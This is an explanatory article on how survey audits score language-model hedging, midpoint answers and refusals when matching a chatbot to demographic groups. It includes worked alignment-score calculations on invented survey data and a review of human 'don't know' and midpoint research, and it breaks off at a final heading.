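# Language-model hedging and refusals that resemble moderate or undecided survey respondents

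## How survey audits match a chatbot's answers to a group of people

In a survey audit, researchers study whose opinions a chatbot reflects by asking it questions that a polling organisation has already put to thousands of people. They then report which group of people, sorted by party, age, income or religion, gave the most similar answers. A model that takes sides is fairly easy to match to a group, but when a model avoids taking sides, the result depends a good deal on how the researcher scores its hedging and refusals.

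In July 2021, the Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 Americans whether a decline in the share of the country belonging to an organised religion is good or bad for society. The five possible answers ranged from "very good" to "very bad", with "neither good nor bad" in the middle. A chatbot asked the same question might pick "neither good nor bad", or write that it depends on what replaces congregations in people's lives. It could also give one paragraph to those who fear a loss of community and another to those who welcome freedom from religious pressure, without taking a side, or reply that it is an AI and does not give views on religion.

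A hedge is an answer that avoids taking a side. Midpoint answers, both-sides answers and "it depends" are all hedges. A midpoint answer is the central option on an ordered scale. A both-sides answer is free text that sets out the opposing views and endorses none. In a refusal, the model declines to choose an option or give any view.

Any of these replies can make the model resemble a group for reasons unrelated to the group's views. A midpoint answer is close to those of any group whose members cluster around the centre of the scale, whether out of conviction, indifference or politeness. If researchers code "it depends" and both-sides answers as the middle option, the model resembles the same groups. If they drop refusals, the match depends only on the questions the model answered. If they compare refusals with item non-response (a person's "don't know", "refused" or blank on one question),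 the model resembles the people who most often leave questions unanswered.

### From the question to the closest group

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known procedure. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) follows the same broad steps with the European Social Survey, whose eleventh wave surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

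The researcher first chooses questions that people have already answered, and this choice determines which evasive answers are possible. Pew's question on religion has a middle option, and its question on whether private citizens should be free to fly drones near crime scenes includes "it depends" among the answers. Other Pew questions have four options, from "very confident" to "not at all confident", with no middle. The European survey also includes questions with and without a midpoint. Its scales from 0 to 10 and from 1 to 5 have an exact centre, but its 21 questions on personal values run from 1 to 6, so even a model that strongly favours the middle has to choose a number slightly to one side.

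Next the researcher obtains the model's answers. Researchers usually study the default answer, which the model gives when it has been told nothing about the user and given no persona. There are two common ways to get it.

One method is to read the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Santurkar and colleagues show the model a question with lettered options, record how probable each letter is as the next token, and ignore all other continuations. This gives a whole distribution from a single prompt, but an answer that presents both sides can never enter the data, since only letters count. Even if the model would most likely have opened with a disclaimer, the researchers still score it on the probabilities it gave the letters.

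The other method is to let the model write its own answer and then classify it. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times, used rules to convert each reply to a number on the survey's scale, and kept the majority answer. This method records evasions, but someone has to decide how to classify them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias tests rather than opinion surveys, illustrates how small details can affect which replies count as refusals. Its filter counted a reply as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. The original pattern missed 20 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe.

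A rule of that kind also splits both-sides answers by their wording, counting one that opens with "I can't take a side, but" as a refusal but not one that opens with "people disagree about this". Researchers also disagree on the categories. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) classes conversational evasions as "soft refusals" rather than hedges. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer anyway.

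The researcher then converts the answers into a distribution, which is the share of the model's answers that falls on each option. To do this, the researcher numbers the options, from 1 for "very good" to 5 for "very bad". Hedges do not always fit the sequence. Where a survey lists "very good", "very bad" and then "neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues assign the values 1, 2 and 1.5. The midpoint is a reasonable value for "neither". It is more debatable for "it depends", because a person who gives that answer may hold firm and opposite views about different cases.

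A refusal has no natural place on such a line. Santurkar and colleagues therefore remove the "refused" option, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compare the refusal rates of models and people separately. Rescaling can change the distribution a great deal. If a model gives "refused" a probability of 90 per cent and "very good" the remaining 10, its rescaled distribution is 100 per cent "very good", and only the separate refusal rate shows how rarely it would have given that answer.

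Wightman and colleagues drop a question for every model if any one of the ten refused it in all 20 attempts. A model that refused 19 times and answered once stays in the comparison, represented by that one answer. Another option is to impute the missing answer, which means filling it in with some value, often the midpoint of the scale. Imputing the midpoint makes refusals indistinguishable from real midpoint answers in the final score.

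Auditors then compare the model's distribution with each group's and name the group whose answers are most similar under the chosen measure. Some group always ranks first, even if its lead is tiny or the model committed itself to very little. As a baseline, Wightman and colleagues compute the scores of an artificial respondent that has no views and always gives the exact centre of the scale. If this respondent resembles one group more than others, the reason must be how that group's members use the scale.

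### The distance and the alignment score

OpinionQA measures similarity with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's. Work here means the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale of options. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that says "not at all" is badly wrong, but a measure that only checks whether the options match would score both as equally wrong.

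The alignment score turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1:

alignment score = the average, over all questions, of 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, excluding "refused". The divisor, N − 1, is meant to be the largest possible distance between two answers, which is four steps on a five-option scale. Dividing by it makes scores comparable across questions. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical on every question. On the question with the values 1, 2 and 1.5, the largest distance is 1, so N must count only the two ordinary options. If it also counted the hedge, the score for that question could not fall below 0.5. "Alignment" here means similarity of opinion, not the safety of an AI system.

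If a model always gives the midpoint answer, its distance from a group is the average number of steps between the group's answers and the centre. Its closest group is therefore the one whose answers are nearest the centre on average, whichever side they fall on. Suppose everyone in one group says the decline of organised religion is "somewhat good", and everyone in another says it is "somewhat bad". The model's "neither" is one step from both answers, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 with each group. On five options, the midpoint is never more than two steps from any answer, so the model's score cannot fall below 0.5, while a model that always chose "very good" could score 0 with a group that always said "very bad".

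Wightman and colleagues use a simpler score that compares the model with one person at a time. They divide the gap between the two answers by the number of options, subtract the result from 1, and average over questions and then over the members of a group. They point out that the same pull towards the centre appears even for a model that answers at random, because a random answer is on average nearer to a person who avoids the ends of the scale. With five options, the expected gap is 1.2 steps for a person at the centre and 2 steps for a person at either end. A model can therefore look closer to cautious respondents even if it doesn't tend towards the middle itself.

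### Response style and position

Survey researchers have long had to deal with response styles, which are habits of using the answer options in a certain way whatever the question is about, such as agreeing with most statements, keeping to the middle, or choosing the extremes. A position is what the answers show about the topic itself, and it should stay the same when the question is reworded.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the difference down as a formula. They work with personality and risk questionnaires, but the logic carries over to opinions. An answer equals

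m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's actual standing on the trait, and b the bias towards one end of the scale. The factor k is +1 for a statement worded in one direction and −1 for a statement worded in the other. Take the statements "the decline of organised religion is good for society" and "the decline of organised religion is bad for society", each with a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A person who welcomes the decline might answer 5 and 1. A person who agrees with whatever comes along might answer 4 and 4. Position moves the two answers apart and the bias moves them together, so a questionnaire with statements of both kinds can separate them. If all the statements point the same way, it cannot.

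This works for habitual agreement, but not for a habit of choosing the middle. A model that answers 3 to both statements gets a bias of zero, because its average is the midpoint, and a position of exactly 3, because its two answers do not differ. A person who has thought about religion and holds a moderate view would get the same scores. Telling them apart requires answers on other subjects. A person with moderate views on religion will usually take a side on something else, such as drones, taxes or how to bring up children, while a model with a habit of choosing the middle will give midpoint answers across unrelated subjects. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, therefore reports the share of answers at the centre and at the ends of the scale, and compares each with the human share. It also reports an index of agreement built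 from statements worded in both directions.

### Three claims that audits can support

Finding that a model's answers are closest to those of moderates does not show that the model is a moderate or that it is making its users moderate.

The alignment score directly measures only statistical similarity. It shows whether the model's distribution of answers is closer to one group's than to another's on these questions, in this format and under this measure. Even a model that gives only midpoint answers can be closer to one group than to another. The model's distribution also depends partly on the scoring decisions described above.

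Saying that a model favours a group's positions is a stronger claim than saying that its answers match the group's, though it need not mean that the model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues state that they do not regard language models as having opinions of their own. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) of psychological testing applied to these systems, uses terms such as "values" only for systematic patterns in what a model writes. Even in this limited sense, the pattern has to follow the content of the questions. If a model treats the decline of organised religion as neither good nor bad, it should also reject one-sided statements about it in either direction, in free text as well as in multiple choice. Ye and colleagues also question whether a psychological measure means the same thing for a model as for a person. A person may answer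 "neither good nor bad" after weighing the matter, while a chatbot may give the same answer because it was trained to stay out of religious arguments, and the survey data would not show the difference.

The claim that a model imposes positions on its users is about its effect on them. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the OpinionQA work, mentions the concern that AI-generated text could shift people's political beliefs without their noticing. The OpinionQA paper partly connects this effect to survey answers, since it holds that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion and can affect what users believe. But it leaves open whether similarity measured with multiple-choice questions carries over to dialogue. A model could pick "neither good nor bad" every time a researcher asked, and still lean one way when helping a user write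 a sermon or a school essay on the same subject. Finding out would require reading what it writes for such users and measuring their views before and after.

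## A worked example: the same evasive answers under different scoring rules

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income. The answers run from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"), and 3 is "neither agree nor disagree". Three groups answer as shown below. These percentages, like all the survey answers in the calculations that follow, are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

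| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Moderates | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Conservatives | 3% | 7% | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The conservatives' distribution of answers is the reverse of the progressives'. Most of the moderates take a side, with 30 per cent agreeing and 30 per cent disagreeing, and the other 40 per cent choose the middle option.

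### The alignment score, step by step

On an ordered scale, cumulative shares give a quick way to compute the distance behind the alignment score. The cumulative share at an option is the percentage of answers at that option or a lower one. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a test of models' cultural awareness across time, gives the formula:

distance = the sum, over every step from one option to the next, of |model's cumulative share − group's cumulative share| × the length of the step

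The difference at each step is the share of answers that has to move across it. This question has four steps, each of length 1, so the alignment score is 1 minus a quarter of the distance.

The first model picks all five options equally often. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compared this uniform baseline with the answers of 43 models. The model's cumulative shares are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, while the progressives' are 50, 75, 90 and 97. The differences of 30, 35, 30 and 17 percentage points add up to a distance of 1.12 steps, which gives a score of 1 − 1.12/4 = 0.72. The moderates' cumulative shares are 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent, which differ from the model's by 10 points at every step, so the distance is 0.40 and the score is 0.90. The score for the conservatives is also 0.72.

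The calculation is even simpler for a model that always gives the same answer, because the distance is the average number of steps between that answer and the group's answers. If the model always picks 3, 50 per cent of the progressives are two steps away on one side and 25 per cent are one step away. On the other side, 7 per cent are one step away and 3 per cent are two steps away. The distance is 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 1.38, and the score is 0.655. For the moderates, the distance is 0.80 and the score is 0.80.

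An answer of 2 means mild agreement with the statement. A model that always picks 2 is 0.88 steps from the average progressive, 1.20 from the average moderate and 2.18 from the average conservative.

| Model | Progressives | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks 3 | 0.655 | 0.80 | 0.655 |
| Picks every option equally often | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Always picks 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.455 |

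Only the model that always picks 2 has taken a side, and it scores closest to the group that mostly agrees with it. The other two score closest to the moderates, and the highest score in the table, 0.90, belongs to a model whose answers don't depend on the question. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared views unless the researcher knows what an uninformative model would score.

Real models are less extreme than either of these, but many favour middle answers. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as synthetic survey respondents, every model chose the midpoint at least as often as people did, and most chose it clearly more often.

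### Why a midpoint answerer matches the least extreme group

The result for the model that always picks 3 does not depend on the particular percentages. Write p1 to p5 for the shares of a group that choose each option. The distance from the model to the group is

2 × p1 + 1 × p2 + 0 × p3 + 1 × p4 + 2 × p5

or, with the matching terms put together, (p2 + p4) + 2 × (p1 + p5). This is the group's mean distance from the midpoint. The two ends of the scale enter the formula in exactly the same way, so everyone in the group could switch to the opposite side and the distance would stay the same. That is why the progressives and conservatives above have equal scores, although they disagree about almost everything on the scale.

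Averaging over many questions changes little. Wightman and colleagues define a respondent's "extremeness" as the mean distance of their answers from the midpoint once all scales have the same length. The least extreme group comes first, so a researcher could rank the groups before running the model. The ranking would then describe the groups, and the model would have contributed only its tendency to choose the middle.

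A group's average answer can be misleading. Suppose a fourth group is polarised, with half its members agreeing strongly and half disagreeing strongly. Its average answer is 3, the same as that of the model that always picks 3. But every member is two steps from the middle, so the model scores only 0.50 with this group.

The uniform answerer scores 0.80 with the polarised group, higher than with the progressives. It scores only 0.70 with a group whose members all choose 3, while the model that always picks 3 would score 1. Always picking the midpoint thus favours groups that cluster near the centre, and answering at random favours groups that spread out over the whole scale. The invented moderates cluster near the centre to some extent but also spread out somewhat, so they rank first under either habit.

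The variance of the answers can distinguish these habits. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance on each question by the square of the scale's length to make questions with different numbers of options comparable. On the five-point question, this gives 0 for the model that always picks 3, 0.075 for the moderates and 0.125 for the uniform answerer. Neither model reproduces the moderates' mixture of views, although the alignment score alone would place both close to that group.

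### Refusals at the midpoint and refusals dropped

Now suppose a model refuses the question 80 per cent of the time and picks 2 otherwise. The groups' answers and the model's behaviour stay the same while the scoring changes.

If the researcher imputes the midpoint for every refusal, the model's distribution becomes 20 per cent at 2 and 80 per cent at 3. Its cumulative shares are 0, 20, 100 and 100 per cent. The moderates' are 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent, so the differences are 10, 10, 30 and 10 points, the distance is 0.60 and the score is 0.85. The differences from the progressives are 50, 55, 10 and 3 points, so the distance is 1.18 and the score is 0.705. The score against the conservatives is 0.655, so the model is closest to the moderates by a wide margin.

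If the researcher drops the refusals and rescales the rest, the model's distribution is 100 per cent at 2, the same as that of the model that always picks 2. Its score is then 0.78 for the progressives and 0.70 for the moderates. A newspaper could report the first result as "chatbot is a moderate" and the second as "chatbot leans left", even though both come from the same replies.

When refusals count as midpoint answers, the closest group depends on how often the model refuses. The model is closest to the progressives until refusals pass 41 per cent, and then to the moderates. At a refusal rate of 25 per cent, its score with the progressives rises from 0.78 to about 0.84, because a quarter of progressives chose 3 or higher and the imputed answers are closer to theirs. So a developer who trained a model to refuse somewhat more often could raise or lower its score with a group without changing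 the opinions it gives.

There is a case for dropping the refusals, because a refusal is not a centrist answer and the few answers this model gives all lean the same way. But the score then rests on one reply in five, while a person using the model would mostly get no opinion from it. Imputing the midpoint makes the score reflect how often the model refuses, but it counts those refusals as midpoint answers that the model never gave.

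*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with two options per item, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats it with each refusal replaced by the most common response to the item. For the model above, the most common answer is 2, so replacing refusals this way would give the same result as dropping them. The results would differ for a model with divided answers. If it refused 80 per cent of the time, chose one option 12 per cent of the time and the other 8 per cent, replacing the refusals would give a 92 to 8 split, compared with 60 to 40 among its actual answers.

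Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can also amount to dropping refusals. Wightman and colleagues drop a question only if the model refuses all 20 times, which the invented model would do about 1 per cent of the time if its attempts were independent. Otherwise, its answer would enter the comparison simply as a 2.

A more cautious researcher could report bounds, which show how far the result could move under different assumptions about the missing answers. If every refusal counted as a 1, the scores would be 0.83 for the progressives, 0.55 for the moderates and 0.27 for the conservatives. If every refusal counted as a 5, the conservatives would come first with 0.88, followed by the moderates with 0.65 and the progressives with 0.37. With four in five replies missing, the data alone do not rule out any of the three groups. These bounds make most sense for people, who may have an opinion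 they don't share. A model that refuses may have no particular answer behind the refusal, although forcing it to choose would produce one.

### Refusal as a category of its own

A researcher can also keep refusals in the data without giving them a place on the scale, as some audits of chatbot conversations do. This requires a distance that ignores the order of the options. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, option by option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares how well base and post-trained models simulate opinion, also describes it as the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

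The drawback is that near misses count as much as complete disagreement. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compromises on the OpinionQA questions by weighting the Wasserstein distance equally with the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure that ignores order. The researcher must still decide what to do with refusals, because they have no place in the answer order that the Wasserstein distance uses.

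On the income question, treating refusals as a separate category gives a third result for the model that refuses 80 per cent of the time. The model is now at a distance of 0.80 from both the progressives and the moderates. It overlaps with them only at option 2, which accounts for 20 per cent of the model's replies and at least that share of each group's. The refusals match nobody, because everyone in the invented survey gave an answer.

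In real surveys some people leave questions blank, and then a separate category can decide the result. Take a yes/no question, with two new groups:

| | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Group B | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Model | 42% | 28% | 30% |

The model differs from group A by 18, 10 and 28 points, and half of the total is 28 points, a distance of 0.28. It differs from group B by 3, 12 and 15 points, a distance of 0.15, so it is nearer to group B.

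Among the replies that do give an answer, the model is instead closer to group A. It answers yes in 42 of 70 cases, or 60 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent in group A and 52.9 per cent in group B. With only two options left, the total variation distance is the gap between the model's percentage and each group's, which is 0.012 for group A and 0.071 for group B. The model's answers therefore resemble group A's, while its rate of unanswered questions is closer to group B's. A single number for each group hides this difference. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the match among actual answers, as Santurkar and colleagues do, is more informative.

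Half of the model's distance from group A comes from the last column. Whether that column should count depends on why people and models do not answer. A member of group B might have had no opinion, wanted to keep an opinion private, or been tired of the survey, while the model might have refused because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. The researcher has put all of these cases into one category because they look alike in the data.

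The result of imputing the midpoint on the yes/no question depends heavily on whether the researcher does it for both people and the model. If yes is 1, no is 2 and every missing answer from either is 1.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.14 for group A and 0.075 for group B. If the researcher imputes only the model's refusals and leaves out the people who did not answer, the distance is 0.15 for both groups. The 30 per cent of the model's replies scored 1.5 are half a step from both yes and no, so they add the same amount to the distance whichever way they are moved. The distance is therefore the same for every group in which between 42 and 72 per cent of those who answered said yes.

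### What goes missing when a question is dropped

If a model refuses a question on every attempt, there are no answers to rescale, and dropping its refusals removes the question entirely. This does little harm if the removed questions are much like the others, but a good deal if they are the ones on which the groups differ.

Suppose a survey has ten questions. Progressives, moderates and conservatives answer eight of them alike, and the model scores 0.80 with each group on those eight. On the other two, the groups divide as they did over income. If the model picks 2 on both, its overall scores are 0.796 with the progressives, 0.780 with the moderates and 0.731 with the conservatives. The progressives' lead is small because the groups differ on only two questions, but it does reflect the positions the model took.

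If the model refuses the two divisive questions and the researcher drops them, the model scores 0.80 with all three groups. The overall score rises slightly, but the scores no longer distinguish the groups. In practice the groups would not tie exactly; the moderates might be closer to the model by 0.005 on the remaining questions, through chance or a slight difference in how they use the scale, and the researcher would report them as the closest group. If the researcher instead keeps the two questions and imputes the midpoint, the moderates also come first, with 0.80 against 0.771 for each of the other groups.

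This is a realistic worry, since models tend to refuse questions on subjects that people argue about. Most of the eight questions that Wightman and colleagues lost in this way concerned either more controversial topics or specific institutions. Kashif and colleagues argue that if a model refuses any questions, filtering out the refusals before scoring leaves part of its behaviour unmeasured. The effect on which group comes out closest depends on which questions are dropped. Even a low overall refusal rate can change the result if all the refusals fall on the few questions that separate the groups.

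Different kinds of non-answer can also distort the result in different directions. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines this in models that sort voters into demographic groups by name. Among the Black voters whom Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to label, the mean age was 47.5 for those it explicitly refused to classify and 55.0 for those it marked as "unknown". Dropping the explicit refusals gave an estimated selection bias in age of −1.28, while dropping the "unknown" cases gave +3.36. An opinion audit that combines refusals and "don't know" answers before dropping them could likewise be mixing losses that bias the result differently.

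The table sets each scoring rule beside the assumption behind it and the group it favoured in the invented surveys.

| Scoring rule | Assumption | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Score refusals at the midpoint | Declining to answer is the same as holding a middle position | The least extreme group, if refusals are frequent: moderates, with a score of 0.85 against 0.705 for progressives |
| Drop refusals and rescale the rest | The refused answers would have looked like the answers given | The group closest to the answers given: progressives, with a score of 0.78 against 0.70 for moderates; group A, at a distance of 0.012 against 0.071 for group B |
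| Keep refusal as a separate category | A model's refusal is comparable to a person's non-response | A group that also leaves many questions unanswered, if the model often refuses: group B, at a distance of 0.15 against 0.28 for group A |
| Drop every question the model always refuses | The remaining questions separate the groups in the same way as the lost ones | Whichever group is closest on the remaining questions: none in the ten-question survey, where all three score 0.80 |

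## Who among human respondents picks the middle, says "don't know" or calls themselves moderate

A chatbot that always gives midpoint answers most closely matches the group whose answers are nearest the middle of the scale. Whether it has anything else in common with them depends on why they answer that way. A person may choose "neither agree nor disagree" after concluding that both sides are partly right. Others choose it because they have never thought about the subject, don't make the effort to work out which way they lean, or would rather not tell an interviewer. People may also have different reasons for saying "don't know" or calling themselves "moderate", and survey researchers have been trying to separate these reasons since at least the 1940s.

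### What people mean by "neither"

Early experiments offered a middle option to one half of a sample and withheld it from the other half. More people chose the middle when it was offered, and slightly fewer said "don't know". But this design can't show why people chose the middle. Someone who takes a side only when there is no middle option may be neutral and have no way to say so, or may already lean to one side but would have used the middle option to avoid thinking about the question.

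Sturgis, Roberts and Smith put this question to respondents themselves in *Middle alternatives revisited* (2012). In spring 2008, interviewers for the polling company Ipsos MORI gave 3,113 people in Britain one of three survey questions at random. The questions were about how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweigh any dangers. Each had five answer options, with a "neither" in the middle. The card listing the options did not include "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if someone volunteered it.

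Everyone who chose the middle then got a follow-up question about why. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or that neither was true. People who picked the last answer explained their choice in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

Most of the middle answers turned out to mean "don't know". The share was 79 per cent for the European Commission, 84 per cent for nanotechnology and 69 per cent for modified foods. Neutral opinions made up 18, 13 and 26 per cent respectively, and the coders could not classify the few remaining answers. On the Commission, 30 per cent of the sample had chosen "neither" and 29 per cent had volunteered "don't know". About half the sample therefore had no opinion of the Commission, counting both hidden and volunteered don't knows, and only about one person in 20 had a neutral opinion.

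This directly affects the kind of score that audits use. On the Commission question, the average British respondent is 0.78 steps from the middle, excluding those who volunteered "don't know", so a chatbot that always answers "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" gets an alignment score of 0.80. Excluding the 246 hidden don't knows as well raises the average distance to 1.17 steps and lowers the score to 0.71, even though the chatbot's answers are the same. About a tenth of the apparent similarity therefore came from people who had no view of the Commission.

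With the hidden don't knows left in the middle, men and people more interested in politics were significantly more satisfied with the Commission. Neither difference was statistically significant after Sturgis and colleagues removed those answers, partly because the analysis shrank from 735 people to 479. The coefficient for political interest barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11, while the coefficient for men fell from 0.30 to 0.18. The scoring of the middle may therefore have affected the comparison between men and women, although both estimates are imprecise.

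These percentages may not hold for every survey question, for two reasons. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that few people follow, and they expect far fewer hidden don't knows on familiar ones. The follow-up question also had no good answer for people torn between strong arguments on both sides, who have an opinion but might not describe it as "right in the middle". On the Commission question, 57 people rejected both reasons offered. Three of them said roughly that there was good and bad, or that it depended on the issue, and the coders counted them as neutral.

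In an earlier experiment, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) asked people who chose the midpoint whether they leaned one way. They found that using these leanings did not make the answers any more valid, and concluded that people who had chosen the midpoint belonged there. Sturgis and colleagues reply that the test could only detect people who were hiding a leaning. People with no opinion have no leaning to reveal, so they would also have seemed to belong in the middle.

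Sturgis and colleagues tried adding a "don't know" option with a new sample that autumn. On the Commission question, it raised the share of "don't know" answers from 24 to 31 per cent. The share choosing "neither" barely changed, at 25 per cent without the option and 24 per cent with it, and about 5 or 6 per cent were neutral in both versions after the follow-up. The extra "don't know" answers came from the satisfied and dissatisfied categories. An auditor therefore can't assume that a survey's middle answers are real opinions just because respondents could have answered "don't know".

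### Saving effort or having no opinion

Two explanations of these answers have competed for decades. One is satisficing, a term the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied to surveys in 1991, which means giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. A respondent may well have an opinion on the estate tax, but saying "don't know" is quicker than remembering what the tax is and weighing it up.

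The other explanation goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that much of the public has no real opinion on many political issues. If interviewers press these people for an answer, their responses are little better than guesses, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. On this view, "don't know" is often an honest answer, and a questionnaire that leaves it out records opinions people don't hold.

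Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, compared the two explanations using nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. People with the least education were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, which suggests that it mostly attracted people who could have given an opinion. Many survey organisations have followed the advice not to offer it.

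The education pattern alone can't show why people say "don't know". People with less schooling might find the questions more tiring, as the satisficing account supposes, or they might know less about the issues and so have fewer opinions to give. A better test is to leave out the "don't know" option and see whether the balance of opinion changes. If people who choose it are hiding real opinions to save effort, the split between supporters and opponents should stay roughly the same. If they have no opinion, they should guess, which would pull the result towards an even split.

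Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, surveyed 4,810 Americans online. Everyone said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects from abortion to capital gains tax, and a random half could also choose "don't know". People with little political knowledge chose it most. People who had the option but still took a side were more confident in their answers than people who never had it, as one would expect if the option removes guesses.

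Offering "don't know" changed the overall balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It had a larger effect on the gaps between groups when a question required knowledge that many people lack, but made little difference on prominent issues. Both explanations therefore seem to hold, but for different questions. Most people can find an opinion on abortion if pressed, while many have none on the estate tax. One respondent complained to Elkjær and Wlezien that the survey had asked about the estate tax a second time without a "don't know" option. The respondent had learned nothing about the tax in between and wanted the second answer treated as invalid.

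Guessing can create an apparent difference between groups. Suppose 70 per cent of people with an opinion support a tax cut, in both a well-informed group and a poorly informed one, but 5 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second have no opinion. If everyone has to choose and those without an opinion split evenly, measured support is 69 per cent among the well informed and 62 per cent among the poorly informed. The groups appear to disagree, and the poorly informed group looks more moderate.

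A chatbot that answers such a question at random, half the time in favour and half against, would have an alignment score of 0.81 with the well-informed group and 0.88 with the group that knows little about tax. It would seem to reflect the second group's views, although the two groups have the same views and the chatbot has none. Its score with the second group is higher because people in that group also guess.

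### Whose views go missing

People who say "don't know" openly differ from those who hide it by choosing the middle answer. Sturgis and colleagues found that 30 per cent of people who volunteered "don't know" about the European Commission were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 46 per cent of the hidden don't knows. The gap was similar for modified foods, where the measure was interest in science, but smaller and not statistically significant for nanotechnology.

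The satisficing account predicts the opposite, because people who care about a subject should be the most willing to make an effort. Sturgis and colleagues think embarrassment explains the pattern better. Someone who follows politics feels they ought to have a view of the Commission, and "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" sounds more like a view than "don't know". The study did not measure embarrassment, so this is an inference from how answers varied with political interest.

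An audit can match the same evasive chatbot with different people depending on how it scores refusals. If it scores them at the midpoint, the chatbot would resemble people who take some interest in politics but have no opinion on the question. If it compares them with item non-response instead, the chatbot would resemble people with less education, political knowledge and interest in politics.

In either case, the chatbot may respond this way for a different reason. People say "don't know" most on questions that require information, such as those about taxes. Chatbots tend to refuse contentious questions, which most people can readily answer. A chatbot and a group of people could therefore leave the same share of questions unanswered but skip different ones. Comparing non-response question by question would reveal this, but comparing overall rates would not.

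Some people who say "don't know" have an opinion but don't want to state it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in 2004 that this can bias results on sensitive subjects such as racial integration, because people with socially unacceptable views can say "don't know" instead of stating them. The missing answers then come mostly from one side. If 60 people in 100 support integration and 40 oppose it, but 15 of the opponents say "don't know", support among the 85 who answer is 71 per cent. A researcher who drops the "don't know" answers would overstate support by 11 points, and would overstate it most in groups where the most opponents say "don't know". A chatbot that supports integration would also look closer to those groups than it is.

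Groups also differ in other answering habits. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000), in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, found that older people, women and people with less education were more likely to agree with any statement they were given. Offering a middle option did not affect this habit, but correcting for the habit made the answers look considerably more valid. A chatbot that agrees with most statements could match these respondents merely because of an answering habit, just as one that stays in the middle matches moderates.

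### "It depends", "neither" and comparisons between countries

People treat "it depends" and "neither" as different answers, though audits often give them the same value on the scale. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, showed 4,679 members of a German online panel four statements about their own personality, such as "I tend to criticize others". A randomly chosen half saw "it depends" as the middle of the five-point scale, and the other half saw "neither/nor". The other options meant nearly the same in both versions.

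Depending on the statement, between 20 and 41 per cent of the panel chose the middle option when it was labelled "it depends", compared with 13 to 27 per cent when it was labelled "neither/nor". Hardly anyone said "don't know" in either version. On the statement "I trust others easily", much of the difference came from mild agreement. About half of the panel said the statement was somewhat applicable to them when the middle option was "neither/nor", but fewer than two in five did when it was "it depends". Many people who lean one way apparently choose "it depends", when the scale offers it, to express a qualified opinion rather than no opinion.

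The statements were about character, so the difference could be larger or smaller on political questions. But the experiment shows how much the label on the middle option can change answers within one country, which calls for caution in audits that compare a chatbot with several countries. Respondents in each country answer in their own language, and a middle option that is close to "neither" in one translation may be closer to "it depends" in another. People who read the second translation would then choose the midpoint more often, even if they held the same views.

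If the German responses to the two versions of the trust question came from two different countries, a chatbot that always picked the middle would have an alignment score of about 0.80 with the "it depends" country and 0.77 with the "neither/nor" country. A lead of 0.03 can decide which group comes first, so an auditor who finds that a chatbot is closest to a particular country should check how that country's questionnaire labels the middle.

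### Who counts as a moderate

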